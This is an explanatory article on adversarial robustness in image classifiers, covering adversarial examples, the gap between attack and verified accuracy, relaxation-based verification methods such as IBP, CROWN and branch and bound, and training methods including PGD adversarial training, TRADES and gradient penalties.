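# Adversarial training, regularisation and verified robustness in image classifiers

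## Robust accuracy, attacks and verified bounds

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the units' weights using pictures labelled with the correct class. For each picture, the network computes one number per class, called the class score ("logit" in many papers), and outputs the class with the highest score.

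Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately makes small changes to an image. Adversarial training aims to improve it by training on altered images, and regularisation by adding a penalty to the training loss. Researchers can test the trained network by attacking it, which means searching for an altered image that it misclassifies, or they can try to prove that no such image exists. A proof is much stronger evidence than a failed search, but it is much harder to obtain, and many networks that withstand strong attacks have not been proved robust.

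### Adversarial examples

In the usual illustration of an adversarial example, a network labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to a human eye. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with this case. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found adversarial examples by optimisation, starting from a picture that the network classified correctly and searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The method succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network they studied. One of their figures shows unrelated photographs, each with a barely visible change, that the network labelled "ostrich".

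The same work also compares adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root-mean-square) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a tiny, carefully chosen change. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, so trying a few thousand random alterations is a poor test of the worst case.

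Szegedy's group searched for the smallest harmful change. In most later work, researchers fix the permitted size in advance and check whether any change of that size does harm. Usually, every pixel value may change by at most ε, the perturbation radius, and all of them may change at once. This measure of size is called the ℓ∞ distance; Euclidean length is another. A colour picture stores each pixel as a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight steps in either direction. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, each with up to seventeen options, so the permitted set holds up to 17^3072 pictures, a number with more than 3,700 digits and far too many to test one by one.

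### The margin and the robustness property

The margin turns the question "is the answer right?" into a number. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_i(x), taken over all classes i other than y,

where x is the picture, y its correct class and f_i(x) the score of class i. If a photograph of a cat scores 4.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", with every other class lower, the margin is 1.5. A positive margin means a right answer, and a negative one a wrong answer.

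A network is robust on a picture at radius ε if the margin is positive at every picture within ε of it. *SoK*, a survey of provable robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), defines verification as an optimisation problem, in which one finds the lowest margin in the permitted set and checks its sign. The permitted set includes the unchanged picture, so a network cannot be robust on a picture it misclassifies. The property is local, because it concerns one picture at one radius and guarantees nothing about pictures outside the permitted set.

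### Three accuracies and their order

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share on which it is robust at the chosen radius, and this is the figure everyone would like to have. In practice researchers usually have to bracket it. Attack accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack, bounds it from above, because a robust image survives every attack. Verified accuracy, the share of test images for which a program has found a proof within a time limit, bounds it from below, because every image with a valid proof is robust. Hence

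verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack finds a harmful change for 30 of those, its attack accuracy is 60%. If a verifier then proves 45 images robust, the true robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. The remaining 15 images are undecided. A stronger attack might break some of them and lower the upper bound, while a better verifier, or the same one with more time, might prove some of them robust and raise the lower bound. Either figure can therefore change because of better testing alone, without any change to the network.

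The gap between verified accuracy and attack accuracy varies widely between networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compares many methods of training one network design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at radius 2/255. The network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses bounds that are quick to compute, had a verified accuracy of 55.99% and an attack accuracy of 56.10%, a gap of eleven images in 10,000. A network with ordinary adversarial training had an attack accuracy of 72.41%, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust in 1,000 seconds each, so the benchmark lists that network's verified accuracy as roughly zero.

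Ten images are a small sample. Even if the verifier could prove a fifth of all the images robust, it would fail on ten in a row about one time in ten. But De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a similar check on 500 images, with a similar network at the same radius, and proved only 1.2% of them robust. So the wide bracket seems real, and these figures are not enough to rank the two networks in the benchmark. Without more proofs, the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be below 56.10% or well above it, which is plausible given its resistance to a strong set of attacks.

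The ordering holds only when all the figures are for the same network, radius and images. One of De Palma's tables lists a network whose verified accuracy, 32.6%, is higher than its attack accuracy, 32.30%, because the verified figure covers only the first 500 test images and the attack figure covers all of them. Papers also use different names for the verified figure. Many call it "certified accuracy", while *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) calls it "provable adversarial accuracy". *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls it "empirical robust accuracy", although most of the literature uses "empirical" for attack results.

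### What an attack or a proof can settle

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, because anyone can check that the altered image lies within the radius and that the network misclassifies it. A failed attack does not prove robustness, since attacks are heuristic searches and, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, can miss adversarial examples that exist. A completed verification proof rules out every successful attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented, but if the proof attempt fails, it remains unknown whether the network is robust on that image.

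The rules of the yearly competition for verifiers reflect this difference. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring for the 2025 round. A tool earned ten points for correctly proving or refuting a property and nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown". It lost 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers generally did not know the right answers beforehand, so when two tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to supply a concrete input. The organisers then ran the network on that input to see whether the violation was real. A claimed proof cannot be checked as quickly, so trust in it depends on the verifier being correct.

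*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, calls a verifier sound if it never misses a violation, even if it raises false alarms, and complete if it raises no false alarms. A verifier must be sound for the verified accuracy to be a lower bound. Completeness is optional and makes verification slower.

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the lowest margin. It does this with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce from the permitted images, and usually others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, for the bound to be valid, a relaxation may add values that no real input could produce but must never omit a value that some real input does produce. If the bound is positive, the lowest margin is also positive and the image is proven robust. If the bound is negative, either the network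 fails on some permitted image or the relaxation was too loose to show that it does not.

Suppose, for example, that the lowest margin within the radius is 0.2, so the network is robust on this image. The worst image an attack finds has a margin of 0.5, and an incomplete verifier computes a lower bound of −1.0 on the margin. Both results are correct, but neither proves that the network is robust on the image, so it counts as undecided.

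Given enough time, a complete verifier would resolve the case with either a proof or a counterexample. Current ones use branch and bound, which splits the problem into subproblems and computes a relaxation for each. But exact verification is NP-complete, and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore set a time limit per image, from Xiao and colleagues' usual 120 seconds to the 1,000 seconds common in recent benchmarks, so even a complete verifier leaves some images undecided. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a network can then have high true robust accuracy but low verified accuracy simply because verification is slow. A verified accuracy therefore means little without the verifier and time limit used.

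### The same order in training

Training works on a loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong and small when it is confidently right. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a problem with two classes and a margin m equals log(1 + e^(−m)). A lower margin gives a higher loss, so the bounds on the margin carry over to the loss with their order reversed:

loss at the attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a relaxation.

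The attacked image belongs to the permitted set, so its loss cannot exceed the highest loss in the set. The relaxation covers the whole set and more, so the loss computed from it cannot be lower than that highest loss. With two classes and the invented margins of 0.5 for the attack, 0.2 for the worst case and −1.0 for the relaxation, the losses are about 0.47, 0.60 and 1.31. The classifier is right whenever the loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. The worst-case loss is below this threshold but the relaxation's is above it, so the image remains undecided even though the classifier is right on the whole permitted set.

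Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss itself. Computing it exactly is as hard as exact verification, so practical methods work with something else:

- Standard training minimises the loss on unaltered pictures and ignores the permitted set.
- Adversarial training runs an attack on each training picture and minimises the loss at the altered picture that the attack returns.
- Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, for example on the size of the weights, and can accompany any of the other methods.
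- Certified training minimises the loss computed from a relaxation, so that the finished network is easier to prove robust.

Adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can become small while the worst-case loss stays large if the attack used in training misses the harmful changes. Certified training reduces an upper bound instead, so the worst-case loss on the training images has to fall with it, but this often reduces standard accuracy. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the best recent methods combine the loss under attack with a loose relaxation. The combined loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound during training, so a verifier has to supply the proofs afterwards.

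### Datasets and usual radii

Most of the evidence comes from three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 6,000 colour images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. TinyImageNet has somewhat larger colour images and 200 classes, and researchers test on its 10,000 validation images. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that Mao and colleagues obtained with standard training of a seven-layer convolutional network, the usual design in research on certified training.

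| Dataset | Picture size | Classes | Training / test images | Usual radii | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 1/255 | 47.96% |

Papers usually give MNIST radii as fractions of the full brightness range, so 0.3 corresponds to 76.5 steps out of 255, nearly ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius. Digits are mostly bright strokes on a dark background and remain legible under changes that would make a small photograph unrecognisable. Useful radii must still be below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A network assigns only one class to that grey picture, so it could be robust on the images of one class at most.

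## Theory: how a robust network can resist proof

A relaxation can be too loose to prove a network robust even when no attack can succeed. A two-neuron network is enough to show how this happens.

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(z, 0). It is "on" when z is positive, and then passes z through unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. Suppose that a network has a single input x, which an attacker may set anywhere between −1 and 1, and that two ReLU neurons both receive x. Suppose also that the margin is

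m(x) = 0.25 + c·ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(x),

where c is a positive weight. The two neurons always have the same output, so their contributions cancel and the margin is 0.25 for every x and every c. No attack can succeed. But a verifier does not tidy up the formula first. It handles the two neurons separately, as it would in a large network where nobody knows which neurons cancel. The cancelling pair comes from Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, who use it without the constant and the weight. Exact duplicates are unlikely in a trained network, but neurons that respond to similar patterns and partly cancel cause the same kind of loss.

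### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from pixels that each lie within ε of their original value. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, IBP uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the upper bound. If a layer's input intervals have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its weighted sums lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval, giving max(l, 0) and max(u, 0) as the new bounds.

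In the example, both neurons get the interval from 0 to 1. Within these intervals, the margin is lowest when the first neuron is at 0 and the second is at 1, so the bound is 0.25 − c. With c = 1 the bound is −0.75, and the proof fails. No single x produces this combination, because the first neuron outputs 0 only if x ≤ 0 and the second outputs 1 only if x = 1. The intervals do not rule it out because they don't include which x produces which value.

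The half-widths in IBP can only add up, because the formula uses absolute values. For example, the weights +c and −c give the margin an interval of width 2c, although its true width is zero. In a deep network, this excess passes through the weights of every later layer. But IBP needs little more than two passes through the network, and De Palma describes it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation.

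### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method tracks how each neuron's output depends on its input. If the lowest input l is at least 0, the neuron is on for every permitted image, and if the highest input u is at most 0, it is always off. In both cases the output is a linear function of the input, which a verifier can use exactly. Unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, are harder to handle because the graph of the function has a bend between l and u.

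For an unstable neuron with input z and output y, the triangle relaxation allows every pair (z, y) that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set containing the neuron's graph. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the real output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). This gap is small if the neuron is almost always on or almost always off. It also shrinks in proportion when training narrows the range of z.

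In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper edge is (x + 1)/2 and the gap at x = 0 is ½. The margin is lowest at x = 0, where the first neuron is on its lower edge and outputs 0, and the second is on its upper edge and outputs ½. This gives a bound of 0.25 − c/2. The triangle lowers the bound by half as much as IBP does because both neurons now share the same x. With c = 1 the bound is −0.25, so this proof fails too.

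Finding the lowest margin under such constraints is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The triangles depend on l and u, and finding the tightest values of l and u takes two more linear programs for each neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that practical networks can have millions of neurons, so researchers usually settle for looser values that take less computation.

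### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids linear programs by bounding each unstable neuron with just one line below and one above. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is y = λz, where the slope λ can be set to any value between 0 and 1.

The calculation runs backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last layer's outputs. Wherever a neuron has a positive coefficient in that function, the verifier substitutes the neuron's lower line, and wherever the coefficient is negative it substitutes the upper line. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and it is never above the true margin. Repeating the step for each layer ends in a linear function A·x + b of the image itself. On all images within ε of an original image x₀, the lowest value of that function is

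A·x₀ + b − ε·(sum of the absolute values of A's entries).

This formula needs no solver, and graphics processors can evaluate it for many problems at once. Computing l and u for each layer requires a separate backward pass, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

In the example the first neuron has coefficient +c and the second −c. Substituting λx for the first and (x + 1)/2 for the second gives

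0.25 − c/2 + c(λ − ½)x,

whose lowest value between −1 and 1 is 0.25 − c/2 − c·|λ − ½|. With the usual choice of λ = 0 or λ = 1 the bound is 0.25 − c, no better than IBP. With λ = ½ it equals the triangle's bound. The slope therefore matters a good deal, and newer versions of the method search for the best one. But no slope does better than the triangle.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound begins with a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem. If that bound is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one in which the neuron's input is at most 0 and one in which it is at least 0. It bounds the margin in each and keeps splitting those it cannot settle. The search ends when every subproblem has a positive bound or the verifier finds a real violation. Some verifiers split the input range instead of splitting on neurons.

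A single split at x = 0 is enough to prove that the example network is robust. For x ≤ 0 both neurons are off and the margin is 0.25. For x ≥ 0 both are on and the margin is 0.25 + cx − cx, which any method that works with linear functions reduces to 0.25, whatever the value of c.

IBP gains much less from the same split. On the half from 0 to 1, both neurons still have the interval from 0 to 1, and the bound is still 0.25 − c. IBP needs input pieces narrower than 0.25/c, so that half must be divided into more than four pieces when c = 1 and more than 400 when c = 100.

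| Method | Lower bound on the margin | c = 1 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, or CROWN with slope 0 or 1 | 0.25 − c | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.25 − c/2 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Triangle relaxation after a split at x = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The single split works only if the verifier also updates the second neuron's range. If it fixes the first neuron as on, which means x ≥ 0, but keeps the old triangle for the second, the second neuron can still output ½ at x = 0. The bound is then still 0.25 − c/2, so the verifier has to split on the second neuron as well. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that most implementations compute hidden-layer ranges only once, at the start, because recomputing them for every subproblem takes too long. The paper's method uses each split to shrink the input range, here from [−1, 1]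 to [0, 1], and then updates the hidden-layer ranges from bounds the verifier has already stored. For a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this update took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full recomputation could take 10 seconds. On some benchmarks the method removed up to 96% of the subproblems. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition.

Branch and bound is complete because a network has finitely many neurons. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear on the remaining inputs and a linear program gives the exact answer. But k unstable neurons can lead to 2^k cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30.

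### What NP-completeness implies

No known method avoids this growth for all networks, and there is good reason to think that none exists. Deciding whether some permitted input violates the property is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that Salman and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017) and Weng and colleagues (2018). A proposed violation is therefore quick to check, but a fast algorithm for finding violations in every network would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have none so far. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, although the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

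If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time verifier that never wrongly certifies a network as robust must fail to certify some robust networks, because one that certified them all would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The result concerns the worst case over all networks, so it does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The difficulty depends heavily on the weights, and therefore on how the network was trained. A network with no unstable neurons on a permitted set is linear there, so one pass of linear bound propagation gives its exact margin, however many neurons it has. Yet small networks can be hard to verify. Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons. They also note that a later exact verifier was fast on networks trained on relaxation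 bounds and much slower on normally trained ones.

### Why adversarial training leaves the weight alone

In the example, the margin is 0.25 at every input an attack can try, so the cross-entropy loss that adversarial training minimises is log(1 + e^(−0.25)), about 0.58, for every value of c. Raising or lowering both weights together changes neither the function nor the loss. If training adjusts the two weights separately, each gradient step moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their average does not change. A network that starts with c = 1 therefore remains robust, but neither IBP nor the triangle relaxation can verify it. A stronger attack makes no difference, because no allowed perturbation lowers the margin.

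A weight penalty does reduce c. The usual penalty adds a multiple of each squared weight to the loss, which shrinks both weights by a fixed percentage at every training step. If that percentage is 1% and c starts at 1, c falls below 0.5 after 69 steps, and the triangle relaxation can then prove the property. After 138 steps, c is below 0.25 and IBP can prove it too. The true margin stays at 0.25 throughout. The penalty makes the network easier to verify but no more robust, so a rise in verified accuracy does not by itself show that true robust accuracy has risen.

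The example favours the penalty in two ways. First, the cancelling weights do nothing useful, so shrinking them does not reduce accuracy, whereas the weights of a real classifier also separate the classes. Second, the penalty does not shrink the constant 0.25. If it shrank the constant at the same rate as c, every bound would shrink in proportion and keep its sign, so no new proof would succeed. A penalty helps only if the part of the network that loosens the bounds shrinks faster than the part that produces the margin. This is plausible because reducing the margin raises the training loss, while removing cancelling weights does not, but only experiments can show how far it holds in trained networks.

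### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines for each neuron cannot remove the loss entirely. Salman and colleagues describe a framework, covering IBP, CROWN and many related methods, in which a verifier replaces each nonlinear layer with a convex function below it and a concave function above it, using a separate input range for each neuron. For ReLU neurons, the tightest such pair is the triangle. No method in the framework can produce a better bound than linear programming with triangles throughout. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the example, it lies at 0.25 − c/2.

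Some verifiers keep the exact ReLU function and solve a dual problem, in which values that ought to agree may differ, and each difference is multiplied by a number and added to the margin. For any set of multipliers, the lowest total is a valid lower bound on the margin, and the verifier looks for the multipliers that make this bound as high as possible. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound is the same as the one from the triangle relaxation, even though these verifiers keep the exact ReLU. They showed that the dual of a relaxed problem reaches the same value as the relaxed problem itself, provided that the functions bounding each layer from above and below have bounded slopes. They also showed that the dual of the original problem does no better than the dual of the tightest relaxation, provided that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer depend on the same input to that layer.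 ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet both conditions, as does max pooling over separate windows.

The example shows why. Each neuron gets its own copy of x, with a penalty of c/2 per unit of difference between the copy and the real x. The sign of the penalty is chosen separately for each neuron. The first neuron's contribution to the total is smallest when its copy is 0, where it contributes nothing. The second neuron's contribution is smallest when its copy is either −1 or 1, and is −c/2 at both. The total is 0.25 − c/2, and no other penalty rates give a higher one. The second neuron's two copies average to 0, which matches the first neuron's copy, and a per-unit penalty can only enforce agreement on average. Averages of points on the graph of a ReLU fill exactly the triangle.

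The theorem identifies the limit but doesn't give its distance from the true margin, which depends on the network. In the paper's experiments on trained networks, even the tightest relaxation closed little of the gap between the robustness bounds from proofs and those from attacks. But the triangle relaxation is exact when all neurons are stable, and training can produce networks on which the limit has little effect.

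### Ways past the barrier

Branching overcomes the barrier by splitting a chosen neuron's behaviour into cases. The neuron is linear in each case, so its triangle relaxation shrinks to a line.

Multi-neuron relaxations consider several neurons together. In the example, such a relaxation uses the smallest convex set containing all combinations of x and the two outputs that can actually occur. The two outputs are equal in each of these combinations, so they are equal throughout the convex set, which consists of weighted averages of those combinations. The bound is therefore exactly 0.25 for any c, without splitting.

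Mao and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that even the tightest convex relaxation, applied to one whole layer at a time, can be wrong by any amount. In one example, x runs from −1 to 1 and two neurons compute u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). The pair (u₁, u₂) moves along a bent path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). Later layers compute 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − ½|, which is never below 1 on this path. But any convex set that contains the path also contains the midpoint of its two ends, (1, ½), where the expression is 0. A relaxation that treats each layer separately cannot exclude that point later, and multiplying the output by a large enough number makes the error as large as one likes. The result also holds for relaxations that cover many layers at once, if they cover only a fixed fraction of the network's depth. A convex relaxation therefore cannot completely replace branching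 unless it covers the whole network.

Combining branching with multi-neuron relaxations can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. For a network that finds the largest of d numbers by comparing them in turn, Mao and colleagues show that branching with single-neuron relaxations needs 2^(d−1) cases, or 524,288 for d = 20, while their multi-neuron relaxation needs only one. But the tightest multi-neuron relaxations take a lot of computation, so reducing the number of cases does not always shorten the running time.

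Semidefinite relaxations use products of neuron values. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that y = ReLU(z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) ≤ 0. The relaxation treats each product in the last condition as a new unknown and arranges these unknowns in a matrix. The actual products would form a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. The relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex. Because the matrix also contains products of different neurons, it restricts how many neurons can take extreme values at the same time, which separate triangles cannot do.

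How much semidefinite relaxations improve on linear ones depends on the network. For the duplicated pair, the semidefinite conditions still permit x = 0 with one neuron at 0 and the other at ½, so the bound is again 0.25 − c/2. But on an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.1, Dathathri and colleagues raised the verified accuracy from 1% with linear relaxations to 88%. With standard semidefinite solvers, memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons and running time with the sixth. Dathathri and colleagues' solver uses memory proportional to the number of neurons, and it can stop early with a valid bound.

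### Limits that no choice of weights removes

The duplicated pair is a clumsy way to write a constant, and a network with smaller weights computes the same function and is easy to verify. For some functions, however, no rewriting of the network makes the bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves this for max(x, y), the larger of two numbers. The natural network for it computes y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The proof shows that any other finite ReLU network for the same function reduces to this form near some point where x = y, and so has inexact triangle bounds on some range of inputs. Verification can still succeed with loose bounds if the margin is large enough.

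The limits of IBP are stricter. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The middle point belongs to one class, represented by a positive output, and the outer two belong to another, represented by a negative output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each point at every radius below 1, and a network with one hidden layer achieves this. But for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, IBP fails to prove this robustness at some radius below 1.

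A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must change sign exactly at −1 and at 1, so its output is 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. With −1 and 1 as the two points, the IBP bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) include 0. At any radius below 1 that is large enough to cover that interval, IBP therefore cannot show that the output around the middle point is positive.

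The theorem depends on requiring a proof at every radius up to the limit. An earlier result, summarised by Baader and colleagues, shows that for any continuous function and any error above zero, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within that error of the function's true range on every box of inputs. For the three points, one such function falls linearly from 1 at the middle point to 0 at a distance of 1. Its lowest value at radius r is 1 − r, so a network with an IBP error of 0.05 allows a proof at radius 0.9, where the lowest value is 0.1, but not at radius 0.99, where it is 0.01. Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as a partial explanation for the low verified accuracies on CIFAR-10, which were then about 60% at best. That inference is weak because benchmarks test at one fixed radius.

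Mirman and colleagues prove a limit for networks with a single hidden layer that applies at a fixed radius. The points are spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes, and the network's output must be exactly 1 or −1 at each point. IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α around 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. The limit is nine points at radius 0.5 and 25 at radius 0.1. It does not apply to deeper networks, and the earlier result guarantees that suitable ones exist for any fixed radius below 1. Finding them may be hard, though. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard.

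## Tests by attack: what adversarial training and penalties achieve

Because robustness is hard to prove, most evidence about robust training comes from attacks on the trained networks. Adversarial training also runs an attack at every training step.

### The min-max objective and PGD

Adversarial training tries to solve two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average, over all training images x, of the highest L(f_θ(x′), y) for any x′ within ε of x.

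Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and y for the correct class. The inner problem is to find the permitted image with the highest loss, and the outer problem is to choose weights that make this highest loss small. Madry and colleagues put adversarial training in this form in 2018. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at the speed that training needs, so they used an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) instead. One PGD step is

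x_new = Π(x_old + η·sign(∇ℓ(x_old))),

where ℓ(x) is the loss at image x for the current weights and the correct class. The gradient ∇ℓ has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves by the same step size η. Π then moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. Suppose that a pixel value was originally 100 and ε is 8, so the range is 92 to 108. If the value is now 107, the sign is positive and η is 2, the step leads to 109 and Π brings it back to 108.

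PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the limit ε applies to each pixel value separately. If the loss were linear, moving every value by η in the direction of its sign would raise the loss by η times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the most that any step of that size could achieve. A real network's loss is not linear, so PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. It usually starts from a random image in the permitted set. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps.

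For each batch of training images, the procedure first runs PGD with the weights fixed. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, treating them as ordinary training data. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations where standard training takes one. In their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) estimate that the extra computation is up to fifty times that of standard training.

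### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the loss in two:

L(f(x), y) + β · (the highest KL(p(x), p(x′)) for any x′ within ε of x).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards right answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the probabilities within the permitted set, whether or not the original answer was right. A PGD attack estimates the highest divergence within that set, much as it estimates the highest loss in ordinary adversarial training.

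The split matches the two ways a network can fail on an image. It can misclassify the unaltered image, or it can classify that image correctly but misclassify an altered version in the permitted set. The number β sets how much the second kind of failure counts.

### Penalties that flatten the loss

Attacks work by raising the loss, so a network whose loss is nearly flat around each image should be hard to attack. For a small change r, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues approximate the loss as

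ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + r·∇ℓ(x) + ½ r·Hr,

where the matrix H contains the second derivatives and describes how the loss curves.

The input-gradient penalty, λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖², reduces the middle term, which can reach ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries within radius ε. Suppose moving any one of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image across the full brightness range would change the loss by only 0.01. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 could raise the loss by 0.96, which is enough to turn many correct classifications into wrong ones.

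A network can also reduce this penalty without becoming more robust. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin m, divided by 1 + e^m and with its sign reversed. If m is 2 and training multiplies all scores by ten, every decision stays the same but the gradient of the loss shrinks by a factor of about six million. Attacks that follow this gradient may then fail even though changes to the input that cause misclassification still exist, which is called gradient masking.

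The Jacobian penalty, λ‖J(x)‖², avoids this problem. J is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel value, and the penalty adds up their squares. Multiplying the scores by ten makes the penalty a hundred times larger. But like the input-gradient penalty, it measures slopes only at x, and they may be steeper elsewhere in the permitted set.

Curvature penalties address that weakness. The version that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2019 is

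λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z points in the direction of the gradient's signs and h is a small distance. If the gradient hardly changes over that distance, the loss curves little in that direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the motivation: adversarially trained networks have a flatter loss than standard ones, so it may be cheaper to train for flatness directly. Low curvature is not enough by itself, however. A linear function has none, and an attacker can still exploit it if its slope is steep.

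Local-linearity penalties cover the whole permitted set. They use the largest error of the linear approximation,

γ(x) = the highest |ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(x) − r·∇ℓ(x)| for any r of size at most ε.

By this definition, the loss anywhere in the set is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(x), where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Qin and colleagues (2019) therefore trained networks to keep γ small, along with the change that the linear approximation predicts at the worst r found. The bound would be a guarantee if they had computed γ exactly, but they estimated it with a gradient-based attack, which can miss the worst r and so underestimate γ.

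### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The measured robustness of a network depends on the attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports results from 53.08% to 55.21% for one TRADES network under several attacks. Researchers once chose the attack, the number of steps and the step size themselves, so a new method's two-point lead over an earlier one could simply mean that its inventors had tested it with a weaker attack.

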